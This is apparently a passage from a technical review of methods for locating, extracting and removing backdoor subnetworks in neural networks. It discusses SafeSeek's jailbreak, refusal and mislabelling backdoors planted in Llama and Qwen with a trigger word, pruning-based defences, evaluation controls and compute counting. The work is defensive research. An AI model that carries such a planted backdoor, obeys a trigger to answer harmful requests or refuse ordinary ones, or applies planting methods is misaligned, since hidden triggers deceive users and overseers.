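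Less evidence exists on how attack success rate (ASR) falls as a backdoored network shrinks, and most of it comes from defenders pruning neurons that have low activation on clean inputs. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), clean accuracy and ASR both stayed high over a wide range of pruning and then dropped sharply together. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies models that generate molecules, found a more gradual decline. Pruning 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of neurons, then retraining on clean data, left ASRs of 95%, 67%, 54% and 47%. These experiments measure how many units a defender must delete from the full network, so ASR could fall differently for a subnetwork running alone.

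### SafeSeek's removal sets

In SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues report one size per backdoor rather than a curve, but they cover two models and three backdoors. Besides the refusal backdoor, they planted a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model answer harmful requests containing "cf", and a mislabelling backdoor, which makes it misclassify news written in a poetic style. This table shows the results of deleting the removal set. "In-domain" prompts come from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, and "out-of-domain" prompts from a different one.

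| Model and backdoor | Neurons deleted | In-domain ASR | Out-of-domain ASR | GSM8k (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 72.5% → 72.0% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 72.6% → 70.9% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 73.8% → 73.3% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
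| Qwen3-8B, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 80.3% → 86.3% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 86.1% → 82.8% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 88.9% → 86.5% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

Deleting less than half a percent of the neurons greatly weakened every backdoor. Scores on HellaSwag changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The damage is clearer in the models' wording. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, overlap with the reference answers on ordinary prompts fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, a much larger drop than on any benchmark.

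The weakest result is the mislabelling backdoor in Llama, which still had an ASR of 30.1% on out-of-domain news. Some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes, since the same network's answers to articles without the trigger had only 90.6% overlap with the correct ones. The same backdoor in Qwen fell to 6.6%, so the poetic trigger alone doesn't explain the result. Yu and colleagues learned each mask from 100 in-domain examples, which may not have covered enough of what the backdoor responds to in Llama.

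### The subnetworks that work alone

The backdoor circuits that Yu and colleagues ran alone achieved an ASR of 100% in all six cases. They are much larger than the removal sets:

| Model and backdoor | Removal set | Sufficient subnetwork | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 1.7% | 4 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 1.7% | 13 |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14% | 8.9% | 64 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 6.8% | 38 |
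| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 3.2% | 25 |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08% | 1.2% | 15 |

The size of a backdoor's removal set is a poor guide to the size of its sufficient subnetwork. Llama's refusal backdoor has the largest removal set but one of the smaller sufficient subnetworks. Yu and colleagues define the two as the same set, but their sizes are inconsistent with that definition.

For the jailbreak backdoors, the small circuits attacked more reliably than the full models, with a retention of 110% on Llama and 117% on Qwen. The circuits therefore don't exactly reproduce the full models' behaviour. The full models may sometimes refuse a harmful request despite the trigger, and the circuits may lack the units that produce those refusals.

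### Does the backdoor overlap with normal abilities?

Nearly all of Llama's refusal circuit is inside the clean network. The same is true of Qwen's, which contains 6.8% of all units and shares 6.75% of all units with the clean network. Yet Yu and colleagues cite the small overlap between the circuit and the clean network as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities.

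The circuit must overlap with the clean network because it is larger than the removal set, which contains the only units outside the clean network. For Llama's mislabelling backdoor, the circuit has 8.9% of the units and the removal set has 0.14%, so at least 8.76% of the units must be in both the circuit and the clean network, whichever units the search picked.

The appendix has the same pattern. Across all six cases, the overlap ranges from 1.15% to 8.82% of units. The 8.82% must belong to Llama's mislabelling circuit, because no other circuit is that big. The 1.15% must belong to Qwen's mislabelling circuit, which has 1.2% of the units, because the sizes of the other sets force a larger overlap. In both cases, the overlap is again nearly the whole circuit.

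A better measure would be the share of the circuit that falls in the removal set. For Llama's refusal backdoor, we would expect about 0.42% by chance. The published figures are too rounded to show whether the real share is higher, since they are consistent with any share from zero to about 3%.

The overlap also doesn't prove that the backdoor relies on the same units as normal abilities. The clean network keeps 99.58% of Llama's neurons, and many of them may contribute little to ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues say that deleting the circuit does so little harm because the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but the network they benchmarked still contained nearly all of the circuit. A researcher could test for separation by deleting the entire 1.7% circuit and rerunning the benchmarks.

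*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* includes a more direct test for backdoors that switch a model's output language. Deleting the attention heads shared by the trigger and normal language control made the models worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger, so the German backdoor used heads that the model also needed for ordinary text. For French, the deletion made almost no difference in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters, possibly because their training data included so much French that they had spare paths for it.

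### Heads, neurons or both

Yu and colleagues repeated the search for Llama's refusal backdoor with different units. These are the results after deleting the removal set:

| Measure | Neurons only | Heads only | Heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share deleted | 0.42% of neurons | 3.61% of heads | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons |
| In-domain ASR | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Out-of-domain ASR | 0.4% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
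| Word overlap with reference answers on triggered prompts | 52.7% | 63.4% | 74.6% |
| GSM8k | 72.0% | 72.9% | 65.1% |
| MMLU | 67.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| HellaSwag | 57.0% | 53.7% | 54.3% |

Deleting neurons gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Deleting 37 of the 1,024 attention heads preserved mathematics and general knowledge slightly better, but the backdoor still worked on about one in seven out-of-domain prompts. Deleting both neurons and heads was best at restoring the answers to triggered prompts, but it lowered the GSM8k score by 7.4 percentage points compared with the backdoored model.

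Yu and colleagues changed the penalties between these runs as well as the choice of unit. For example, the penalty for putting a neuron in the backdoor circuit was 10 in the combined search and 5 in the neuron-only search. In the head-only search, they did not train the backdoor circuit to carry out the attack, so that run does not show the size of a subnetwork sufficient for the attack.

The percentages are also hard to compare, because one head contains far more weights than one neuron. *MIB* instead measures a circuit's size by counting its connections and dividing by the number of possible connections. If a component has ten outgoing connections and the circuit keeps half of its neurons, that component counts as five connections. Researchers can then compare the sizes of circuits made of different units.

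### Sanitizer's size sweep

Luo and Chow also ran Sanitizer with subnetworks smaller and larger than its 20% default, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Units kept per layer | GPU memory per client model | Server time per training round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117 MB | 16.8 seconds |
| 20% | 194 MB | 28.1 seconds |
| 40% | 379 MB | 38.9 seconds |

The defence worked almost as well at 10%, half the default size, and used about 40% less memory and time.

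Luo and Chow tested nothing below 10%, so attack success may not fall sharply until the subnetwork is well below that size. Their results also describe the whole defence, so finding the smallest sufficient subnetwork would require running each size alone on triggered images, including sizes below 10%.

### How the planting method could change the sizes

Yu and colleagues planted all their backdoors with 1,000 training examples, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two much thinner matrices. At their rank of 16, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how complex the change can be, but the correction can still alter every row of the matrix, so the change isn't confined to a few neurons. Full fine-tuning, or poisoning the original training data, might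 produce larger or smaller circuits.

Other ways of planting a backdoor can make it much harder to isolate. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) used poisoned examples with correct labels to attack spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The network learned the trigger with neurons it also used for normal inputs. Deleting the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by 4 percentage points left the ASR unchanged in several tests and did not reliably reduce it in the others.

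*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can plant in a vision transformer without training data. Pruning 7% of the neurons in part of each block cut clean accuracy from 78.88% to 57.26% but barely affected the ASR. Both experiments chose neurons by their activity on clean inputs, so a learned mask might have done better. Even so, SafeSeek's 1.7% may not hold for a backdoor planted in another way, so a new sweep should begin with much larger subnetworks.

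## Checking that the extracted subnetwork is the backdoor

A subnetwork can have a high attack success rate (ASR) without being the backdoor, so checking it takes a different test for each of three errors. The subnetwork may give the attacker's output for every input, or it may respond only to the exact trigger used in the search. The mask search may also have created the behaviour instead of finding it.

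### Constant output

If pruning damages a ten-class network so badly that it gives every image the target label, its ASR is 100%. Its clean accuracy is 10%, because one image in ten belongs to the target class. A network with a perfect backdoor that otherwise guesses at random would have the same scores.

The "winning Trojan ticket" of Chen and colleagues has an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, but these scores don't establish that it responds to the trigger. Chen and colleagues calculated ASR over all the test images, including those of the target class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each class. A network that ignores the trigger could get the same scores by labeling 9,449 images as the target class, including all 1,000 that belong there, and classifying 138 of the other 551 correctly.

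If a network ignores the trigger, its clean accuracy can be at most

1/K + (1 − ASR),

where K is the number of equally common classes. The first term covers the images that belong to the target class, and the second covers those that get any other label. For the ticket, this limit is 15.51%, so an accuracy of 11.38% doesn't rule out constant output. The subnetworks that Luo and Chow extracted averaged an ASR of 99.98% and a clean accuracy of 14.60%. Their limit is 10.02%, so at least some of them respond to the trigger. However, exceeding the limit by a few points proves only that the trigger changes the label of a few percent of images.

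A more direct test subtracts the share of clean images given the target label from the ASR on the same images. The test excludes images from the target class. A researcher running the size sweep has already recorded the clean-image share. The difference is zero for a network that ignores the trigger. If the ASR is 95% and the share is 10%, the trigger accounts for 85 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues do not report the share for clean images, but their trigger-recovery results give some indirect evidence. If the ticket already gave clean images the target label, the search for a trigger on those images would find a patch of almost zero size. The patch it found had an L1 norm of 40.4, which suggests that the ticket's output was not constant. This is not conclusive, because the search may enlarge a patch to make the network more confident even after the label has changed.

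The recovered trigger's ASR of 99.6% would be stronger evidence if Chen and colleagues had measured it on the original full network, which classifies clean images well. They write in the appendix that they added the trigger to test images, but they don't state which network classified them. It was probably the pruned network, because a trigger they recovered for a class with no backdoor had an ASR of 58.5%, which would be surprising on the full network. They had found that trigger by searching a subnetwork that had lost both its clean accuracy and its ASR. If they did use the pruned network, the 99.6% doesn't rule out constant output, since any patch would appear to work on a network that always outputs the target label.

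A circuit extracted from a language model may refuse every prompt, with or without the trigger, so the test needs to include prompts without it. Removing components to disable the backdoor requires a similar check, because a model that has stopped working, like SafeSeek's clean network without the straight-through estimator, can have an attack success rate of zero.

### Masks that create the behaviour

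Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. A mask over 11 million weights has far more freedom than it needs to fit 100 examples, so the search could build a trigger detector from weights that did not form one in the full network. Four runs can help distinguish a detector built this way from one that was already there. All four should keep the same fraction of weights, and the three that learn a mask should also use the same number of examples and training steps.

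| Run | ASR if the backdoor was already there | ASR if the mask created it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, backdoored network, planted trigger | High | High |
| Learned mask, backdoored network, false trigger | Low | High |
| Learned mask, clean network, planted trigger | Low | High |
| Random mask, backdoored network, planted trigger | Low | Low |

A false trigger is a pattern the attacker never used, paired with the same target output. The random mask should keep the same number of units in each layer as the learned mask. Otherwise, it may fail only because it has emptied a small layer.

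Random masks are the weakest of these controls, because a mask that had created the behaviour would also beat a random one.

A clean network gives a better comparison. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same triggered images through a backdoored network and a matching clean one, and measures the backdoor's effect as the difference in attack success rate. To test an extraction, a researcher also has to repeat the mask search on the clean network.

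Chen and colleagues retrain the weights during pruning, so their equivalent control is to train on clean data. The patches recovered from the resulting ticket ranged in size from 240 to 476 across the ten classes. With poisoned data, the patch for the target class had a size of 29.8. This is good evidence that the poisoned data caused the difference.

Xie and colleagues found with their backdoor expert that clean networks can contain accidental shortcuts that work like triggers, so the check needs more than one clean network and more than one false trigger. The clean networks should also differ in how they were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a backdoor detector for language models and found that two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the detection threshold. After the weight changes were rescaled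 to a typical size, the detector flagged all 50 backdoored models and none of six clean ones.

Even with no false alarms in six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 clean models with no false alarms, which is practical for small image classifiers but would require a lot of compute for language models.

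### New inputs and altered triggers

A mask search usually uses the same trigger in every example. Testing on new images shows whether the mask depends on the images used in the search, but the trigger also needs to vary. A researcher can move a sticker or change its size, colour or opacity. For a phrase, they can change the capitalisation, replace a word or move the phrase to another part of the prompt.

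The full network should get the same variants, because it may not respond to all of them either. For example, suppose two subnetworks extracted from the same classifier give these ASRs:

| Version of the sticker | Full network | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the search | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Moved by four pixels | 91% | 22% | 89% |
| Different colour | 6% | 3% | 71% |

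Subnetworks A and B look equally good with the original sticker. Subnetwork A fails when the sticker moves, so it has kept only part of the backdoor. Subnetwork B responds to a colour that the full network mostly ignores. Its mask may have created a broader detector, or removed units that normally stop the network from responding to the wrong colour.

Chen and colleagues repeated their procedure with the planted patch in the bottom left corner instead of the upper right. The trigger recovered from the new ticket had an ASR of 86.7%, compared with 10.5% for the trigger recovered from the full network. This shows the procedure can work with a patch in another position. Testing whether one ticket generalises would require moving the patch without extracting a new ticket.

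### Networks with labelled backdoor neurons

A researcher can also test a search method on a network whose backdoor is in a known place. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, built a backdoor subnetwork with less than 0.05% of the capacity of VGG-16. If a search returned 2% of that network, the result would be more than 40 times the size of the backdoor. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be much more spread out than one designed to be small.

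In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) created a larger benchmark of 1,654 backdoored image classifiers. They planted each backdoor in chosen neurons, either one or two per layer or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer. According to its *Database Organization*, every network comes with a list of these neurons and triggered test data, so other researchers can use the benchmark to test their own methods.

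Xiao and colleagues compare the planted neurons F with the neurons L that a method selects, using a weighted Jaccard index:

WJI = |F| × (total weight of the planted neurons found) / |F ∪ L|.

Each planted neuron's weight is its share of the planted neurons' combined contribution to the network's response to the trigger, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose four planted neurons have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a method selects the first two and two wrong ones. The two correct neurons have a total weight of 0.7, and the planted and selected sets together contain six different neurons, so the score is 4 × 0.7 / 6 = 47%.

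Six methods averaged only 17.64% on CIFAR-10. The best two were channel Lipschitz pruning and Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The last column shows roughly what a random choice of the same size would score:

| Neurons planted | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two per layer | 81.8% | 34.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% of each layer | 39.1% | 39.1% | 2.6% |
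| 10% of each layer | 27.5% | 36.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% of each layer | 18.8% | 34.2% | 11.1% |

Channel Lipschitz pruning works very well when the backdoor is in one or two neurons per layer, but is not much better than chance when the backdoor takes up 20% of each layer. A method tested only on tiny constructed backdoors could therefore look much more reliable than it is.

Xiao and colleagues also gave both methods the number of neurons to select in each layer, which a real defender would not know. Two of the other four methods searched only the second-to-last layer, which partly explains their low scores. All six used clean samples or the weights, so the results do not show how accurately a mask trained on the real trigger would find the planted neurons.

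The labels may also miss part of the backdoor, because Xiao and colleagues trained the final classification layer as well in three of the four attacks. They kept a network only if disabling the planted neurons lowered its ASR by more than 50 percentage points. This excluded about 37% of the networks they made, probably including many whose backdoors could also work through other neurons. Some of the remaining networks are unrealistic. When 20% of each layer's neurons were planted, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 59% and 72%, depending on the architecture, compared with about 90% for clean networks.

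For networks without labels, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses trigger-activated change instead, as Lin and colleagues did. It then measures how many of the top-ranked neurons each method finds. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did well on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs when only the very top neurons counted, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet.

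### Deleting the subnetwork

Deleting the extracted units from the full network tests whether the attack depends on them and whether normal behaviour does too. The ResNet-18 results in *BDefects4NN* show that this test can be hard to interpret. The table gives the percentage-point drops in clean accuracy and ASR after deleting either the labelled neurons or the same number of neurons chosen by channel Lipschitz pruning. ASR was about 99% before deletion.

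| Neurons planted | Labelled neurons: drop in accuracy / ASR | Channel Lipschitz pruning: drop in accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One or two per layer | 0.2 / 92.9 | 0.3 / 92.6 |
| 5% of each layer | 14.0 / 80.1 | 15.9 / 80.4 |
| 10% of each layer | 28.5 / 89.8 | 34.0 / 69.4 |
| 20% of each layer | 50.6 / 95.6 | 59.2 / 11.0 |

Deleting the backdoor's neurons can therefore greatly reduce clean accuracy, because the network may also use them for ordinary images. Even a 50-point drop doesn't necessarily mean that the search found the wrong units. Deleting random sets of the same size helps show how much of the drop comes from removing that many units.

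Retraining the labelled neurons on clean data avoided this damage. With 20% of each layer planted, it cut the attack success rate by 90.2 points on average across four architectures, and clean accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

In the bottom right cell, the ASR is still about 89% after deletion, but clean accuracy is only about 13%. The attack may have survived, or the damaged network may be giving most images the target label. Comparing clean and triggered images as described above would distinguish the two.

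The attack can also keep working through units outside the extracted set. Deleting exactly the labelled neurons in the 5% networks left an ASR of about 20%, possibly because the final layer also learned part of the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other patterns could still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance. The variants used to test the subnetwork are therefore worth rerunning on the network left after deletion.

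Xiao and colleagues disabled all but the planted neurons in traffic-sign networks with three of the attacks, and the ASR fell by an average of 71 points. They attribute the drop to the networks losing their general ability to process images. The labels therefore identify neurons that the attack needs, but those neurons usually cannot carry it out alone.

A good sufficient subnetwork should contain most of the labelled neurons as well as others that support them. The weighted Jaccard index would penalise it for including the supporting neurons. A fairer measure is the share of labelled neurons that the subnetwork contains, divided by its kept fraction. If it keeps 10% of the units and contains 80% of the labelled neurons, it contains eight times as many of them as a random subnetwork of the same size would on average.

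### Backdoors that are hard to locate

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed so that no efficient test of the weights can reliably distinguish the network from a clean one, assuming that a certain statistical problem cannot be solved efficiently. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when many parties train a model jointly, poisoning can leave harmful and useful parameters so similar that pruning also damages normal performance. In either case, failing to find a small, separate subnetwork is not evidence that the network is clean.

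### Gaps in published evaluations

Many papers on backdoor defences leave out results that these checks need. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 of them, published between 2018 and 2025, in *SoK*. Papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but reported clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean network. About 42% of the defences were not tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

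More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and results on these small datasets can be misleading. The reviewers tested a selection of defences, including on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images. On that dataset, only a method that screens the data before training stopped the attacks and kept clean accuracy high. Every method that works on a finished network either left the ASR high or destroyed clean accuracy. An extraction method that passes all its checks on CIFAR-10 therefore still needs testing on a larger network and a harder dataset.

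## Counting parameters and operations

Once a subnetwork has passed these checks, a researcher can count how many parameters and operations it saves. The fraction of channels or weights kept is a poor guide to these savings. Keeping 20% of a network's channels usually leaves about 4% of its parameters, but keeping only 1% of its weights may save no computation if those weights are scattered through the network.

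The number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs. The usual measure of computation is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies a weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. One MAC normally counts as two floating-point operations (FLOPs), but some papers report MACs under the name FLOPs. A comparison between two papers can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

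### The formulas

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) writes a fully connected layer as y = Wx + b. With C_in inputs and C_out outputs, W has C_in × C_out weights, and the layer uses each weight once per input vector x.

A convolution uses each weight many times because it slides a small filter across the image. In an example from Tasou and colleagues, a 2×2 filter fits into a 3×3 image in four positions. The filter has four weights, so the layer performs 16 MACs.

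| Layer | Parameters | MACs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | C_in × C_out | C_in × C_out |
| Convolution with a k×k filter | k² × C_in × C_out | k² × C_in × C_out × output height × output width |
| Depthwise convolution (one filter per channel) | k² × C | k² × C × output height × output width |

These formulas leave out biases, which add one parameter per output and very little arithmetic.

A transformer consists mostly of fully connected layers that process every token. Each weight takes part in one MAC per token, so the cost is about two FLOPs per parameter per token. The input embedding table is an exception, because the model only looks up one row of it. Attention adds a cost that depends on the length of the text, since each token is compared with the tokens before it:

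FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 4 × L × n × d,

where N is the number of parameters without the input embedding, L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens to compare with, and d is the number of heads times the width of each head. For Llama-3.1-8B, N is about 7.5 billion, L is 32 and d is 4,096. The weights cost 15 billion FLOPs per token. Attention adds only 0.5 billion at 1,000 tokens, but it costs as much as the weights at about 29,000.

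### One layer

A 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and an 8×8 output has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 parameters. Applying them at each of the 64 output positions takes 37.7 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

If the subnetwork keeps 51 of the layer's 256 input channels and 51 of its 256 output channels, about 20% of each, the layer has 9 × 51 × 51 = 23,409 parameters and performs 1.5 million MACs. Both counts are 4.0% of the original because they scale with the product of the input and output channels, and 20% of 20% is 4%. If the previous layer kept all 256 channels, this layer would have 9 × 256 × 51 = 117,504 parameters, or about 20% of the original.

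The backdoor subnetwork that Qi and colleagues planted in VGG-16 took up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. If capacity means parameters, and the subnetwork is equally narrow in every layer, it could use up to about 2.2% of the channels. A convolutional layer's parameter count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, and 2.2% of 2.2% is about 0.05%.

### A whole ResNet-18

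The version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has an opening convolution, four stages and a final classification layer. Each stage after the first doubles the number of channels and halves the height and width of the image:

| Part | Channels | Output size | Parameters | MACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 64 | 32×32 | 1,728 | 1.8 million |
| Stage 1 | 64 | 32×32 | 0.15 million | 151.0 million |
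| Stage 2 | 128 | 16×16 | 0.52 million | 134.2 million |
| Stage 3 | 256 | 8×8 | 2.10 million | 134.2 million |
| Stage 4 | 512 | 4×4 | 8.39 million | 134.2 million |
| Classifier | 10 outputs | – | 5,130 | 5,120 |
| Total | | | 11.17 million | 555.4 million |

Stage 4 has 75% of the parameters but performs 24% of the MACs. Stage 1 has 1.3% of the parameters but performs 27% of the MACs, because it applies each weight at 1,024 positions, compared with 16 in stage 4.

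The location of the kept channels therefore matters a great deal. The three subnetworks below all keep 950 of ResNet-18's 4,800 channels:

| Where the kept channels are | Channels per layer in stages 1 to 4 | Parameters | MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 12, 25, 51, 102 | 0.44 million (4.0%) | 21.4 million (3.8%) |
| Mostly in early stages | 64, 94, 16, 16 | 0.48 million (4.3%) | 230.8 million (41.6%) |
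| Mostly in stage 4 | 8, 8, 16, 158 | 0.72 million (6.4%) | 14.9 million (2.7%) |

The subnetwork with mostly early channels has fewer parameters than the one with mostly late channels, but it needs 15 times as many MACs. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the kept fraction.

### Zeros that still cost time

All these savings depend on removing the channels from the network, not just masking them. With a mask, as in the SafeSeek method of Yu and colleagues, the model still calculates every neuron and then discards most of the results. Run this way, a circuit with 1.7% of Llama's neurons takes slightly more compute than the full model, because of the extra multiplications by the mask.

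Ordinary software multiplies matrices with dense kernels, routines that process every entry whatever its value. PyTorch's *Accelerating Neural Network Training* explains that setting weights to zero therefore saves no time or memory. A subnetwork that keeps 1% of the weights and sets the rest to zero still performs every multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) of the full network.

A sparse format saves memory by storing only the nonzero weights, but it must also store their positions. The common compressed sparse row (CSR) format stores each weight with its column number, plus the position where each row begins. In the example layer, keeping 1% of the weights leaves 5,898. At 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per column number, the compressed layer takes up 3.2% of the original space, and most of that space holds positions. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse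 Deep Neural Networks*, put this overhead at up to 200% of the space for the weights themselves. With these sizes, CSR saves space only if the mask keeps less than a third of the weights. If the mask keeps more than about 6%, recording the positions with one bit per original weight takes less space than CSR.

Sparse kernels can skip the zeros, but scattered weights cause irregular memory access and leave much of a GPU's parallel hardware idle. Mishra and colleagues say unstructured pruning brings a negligible and sometimes negative speedup, even with 95% of the weights removed. They cite one method that removed about 92% of a network's weights without losing accuracy, but in a pattern that hardware couldn't use. Channel pruning made ResNet-50 twice as fast but lowered its accuracy by nearly 1.5%. More regular patterns can bring practical speedups when 80–90% of the weights are zero, according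 to *VENOM* (2023), which describes a sparse format for GPUs. Even then, the speedup is usually smaller than the operation count implies.

A very sparse mask may leave some channels with no weights, which a researcher can remove. If 0.05% of the example layer's weights remained, scattered at random, about 32% of its output channels and 32% of its input channels would be empty. Removing both would leave a dense layer with 47% of the original MACs. At 1%, each output channel would have 23 weights on average, and almost none would be empty. Real masks are not random, so it is worth counting the empty channels before ruling out a speedup.

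### 2:4 sparsity

Some GPUs can exploit a pattern of zeros called 2:4 sparsity, in which every group of four consecutive weights contains at least two zeros. The hardware stores two values from each group, along with a 2-bit position for each. For example, (0.5, 0, 0, −0.3) becomes (0.5, −0.3) with positions 0 and 3. At 16 bits per weight, a group shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a 44% reduction.

The GPU uses the positions to select which inputs to fetch, so it performs half the MACs. Mishra and colleagues measured speedups close to 2× on large matrices, and NVIDIA measured 1.3× to 1.6× on matrices from a pruned version of the language model BERT-Large. AMD supports the same pattern on its GPUs through the hipSPARSELt library.

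The standard procedure keeps the two largest weights in each group, so it can discard a large weight if two others in the group are larger. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes how reordering the columns of the weight matrix reduces this problem. The layer's output stays the same if its inputs are reordered in the same way. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, reordering the columns raised the total magnitude of the surviving weights from 83.7 to 102.9.

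2:4 sparsity can at most halve the arithmetic, which is its main limitation for a backdoor subnetwork. If a mask keeps a random 1% of the weights, about one in 250,000 groups of four contains more than two kept weights, so nearly the whole layer already fits the pattern. But the format stores two values for every group even when all four are zero, so the GPU would still perform about 50 times as many MACs as the kept weights need.

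This table compares the options for the example layer at 16 bits per weight:

| Version of the layer | Storage | MACs performed | Faster in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 1,180 KB | 37.7 million | – |
| 1% of weights, dense kernel | 1,180 KB | 37.7 million | No |
| 1% of weights, CSR and a sparse kernel | 25 KB | 0.4 million | Depends on the kernel and hardware |
| 2:4 sparsity | 664 KB | 18.9 million | Up to 2× on supported GPUs |
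| 51 channels on each side | 47 KB | 1.5 million | Usually |

### Cutting out a narrow network

In their Sanitizer method, Luo and Chow turn the selected units into a separate, smaller network that ordinary dense kernels can run. For a ResNet-18, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Build a narrow network.** Use the same layers in the same order, with the same input size and number of classes, but fewer channels. Keeping 20% and rounding down gives 12, 25, 51 and 102 channels in the four stages.
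2. **Copy the weights.** Copy a weight only if the units at both ends are in the subnetwork. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, and its weight matrix has the rows (0.2, 0.5, −0.1), (0.7, −0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.1, 0.9), one per output. Keeping outputs 2 and 3 and inputs 1 and 3 leaves (0.7, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.9).
3. **Match the batch normalisation.** This operation rescales each channel using four stored numbers: a mean, a standard deviation (usually stored as a variance), a scale and a shift. Copy these numbers for the kept channels.
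4. **Align the residual branches.** A residual block adds its input to its output, channel by channel, so both need the same number of channels.
5. **Copy the classifier.** Keep all ten outputs, but only the weights from the 102 remaining channels.

The two branches must keep the same number of channels, and those channels must also match. If one branch keeps channels 3, 7 and 9 and the other keeps 3, 8 and 9, the narrow network will add channel 7 to channel 8 and give wrong answers without raising an error. The safest solution is to select one set of channels for all the layers whose outputs are added together. In stage 1 of ResNet-18, that includes the opening convolution and the last convolution of each block. The first convolution in each block can have its own selection.

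Batch normalisation can cause another silent error. If a mask sets a channel's weights to zero, the convolution outputs zero, but batch normalisation then turns this into

shift − scale × mean / standard deviation.

A channel masked before batch normalisation can still output a nonzero constant. With a shift of 0.2, a scale of 1, a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it outputs 0.7 for every image. Cutting the channel out removes this constant, which may change the result. Applying the mask after batch normalisation avoids the problem, because the masked channel then outputs zero.

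A quick way to catch both mistakes is to run the masked network and the narrow network on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. Their outputs should agree to within rounding error.

In a depthwise convolution, each output channel depends on one input channel, so the selected input and output channels must match. In a vision transformer, Luo and Chow extract whole attention heads along with their channels and the matching hidden units in the feed-forward layers.

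### Published counts

Luo and Chow appear to be the only researchers who have published both the parameters and the FLOPs of an extracted backdoor subnetwork beside those of the full model. All three of their networks classify CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | Parameters, full → subnetwork | Share left | FLOPs, full → subnetwork | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million → 0.444 million | 4.0% | 1,116 million → 43.7 million | 3.9% |
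| MobileNetV3 | 1.68 million → 0.081 million | 4.8% | 5.15 million → 0.337 million | 6.5% |
| Vision transformer | 16.55 million → 0.640 million | 3.9% | 8,535 million → 333 million | 3.9% |

The formulas reproduce the ResNet-18 figures. The widths 12, 25, 51 and 102 give exactly 444,218 parameters, including batch normalisation. The full network's 555.4 million MACs correspond to 1,111 million FLOPs, so Luo and Chow count two FLOPs per MAC and probably add a few more for batch normalisation and similar steps.

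MobileNetV3 shrinks less, probably because it relies on depthwise convolutions. Their parameter and operation counts are proportional to the number of channels, so keeping 20% of the channels leaves 20% of the parameters and operations, compared with 4% in a standard convolution.

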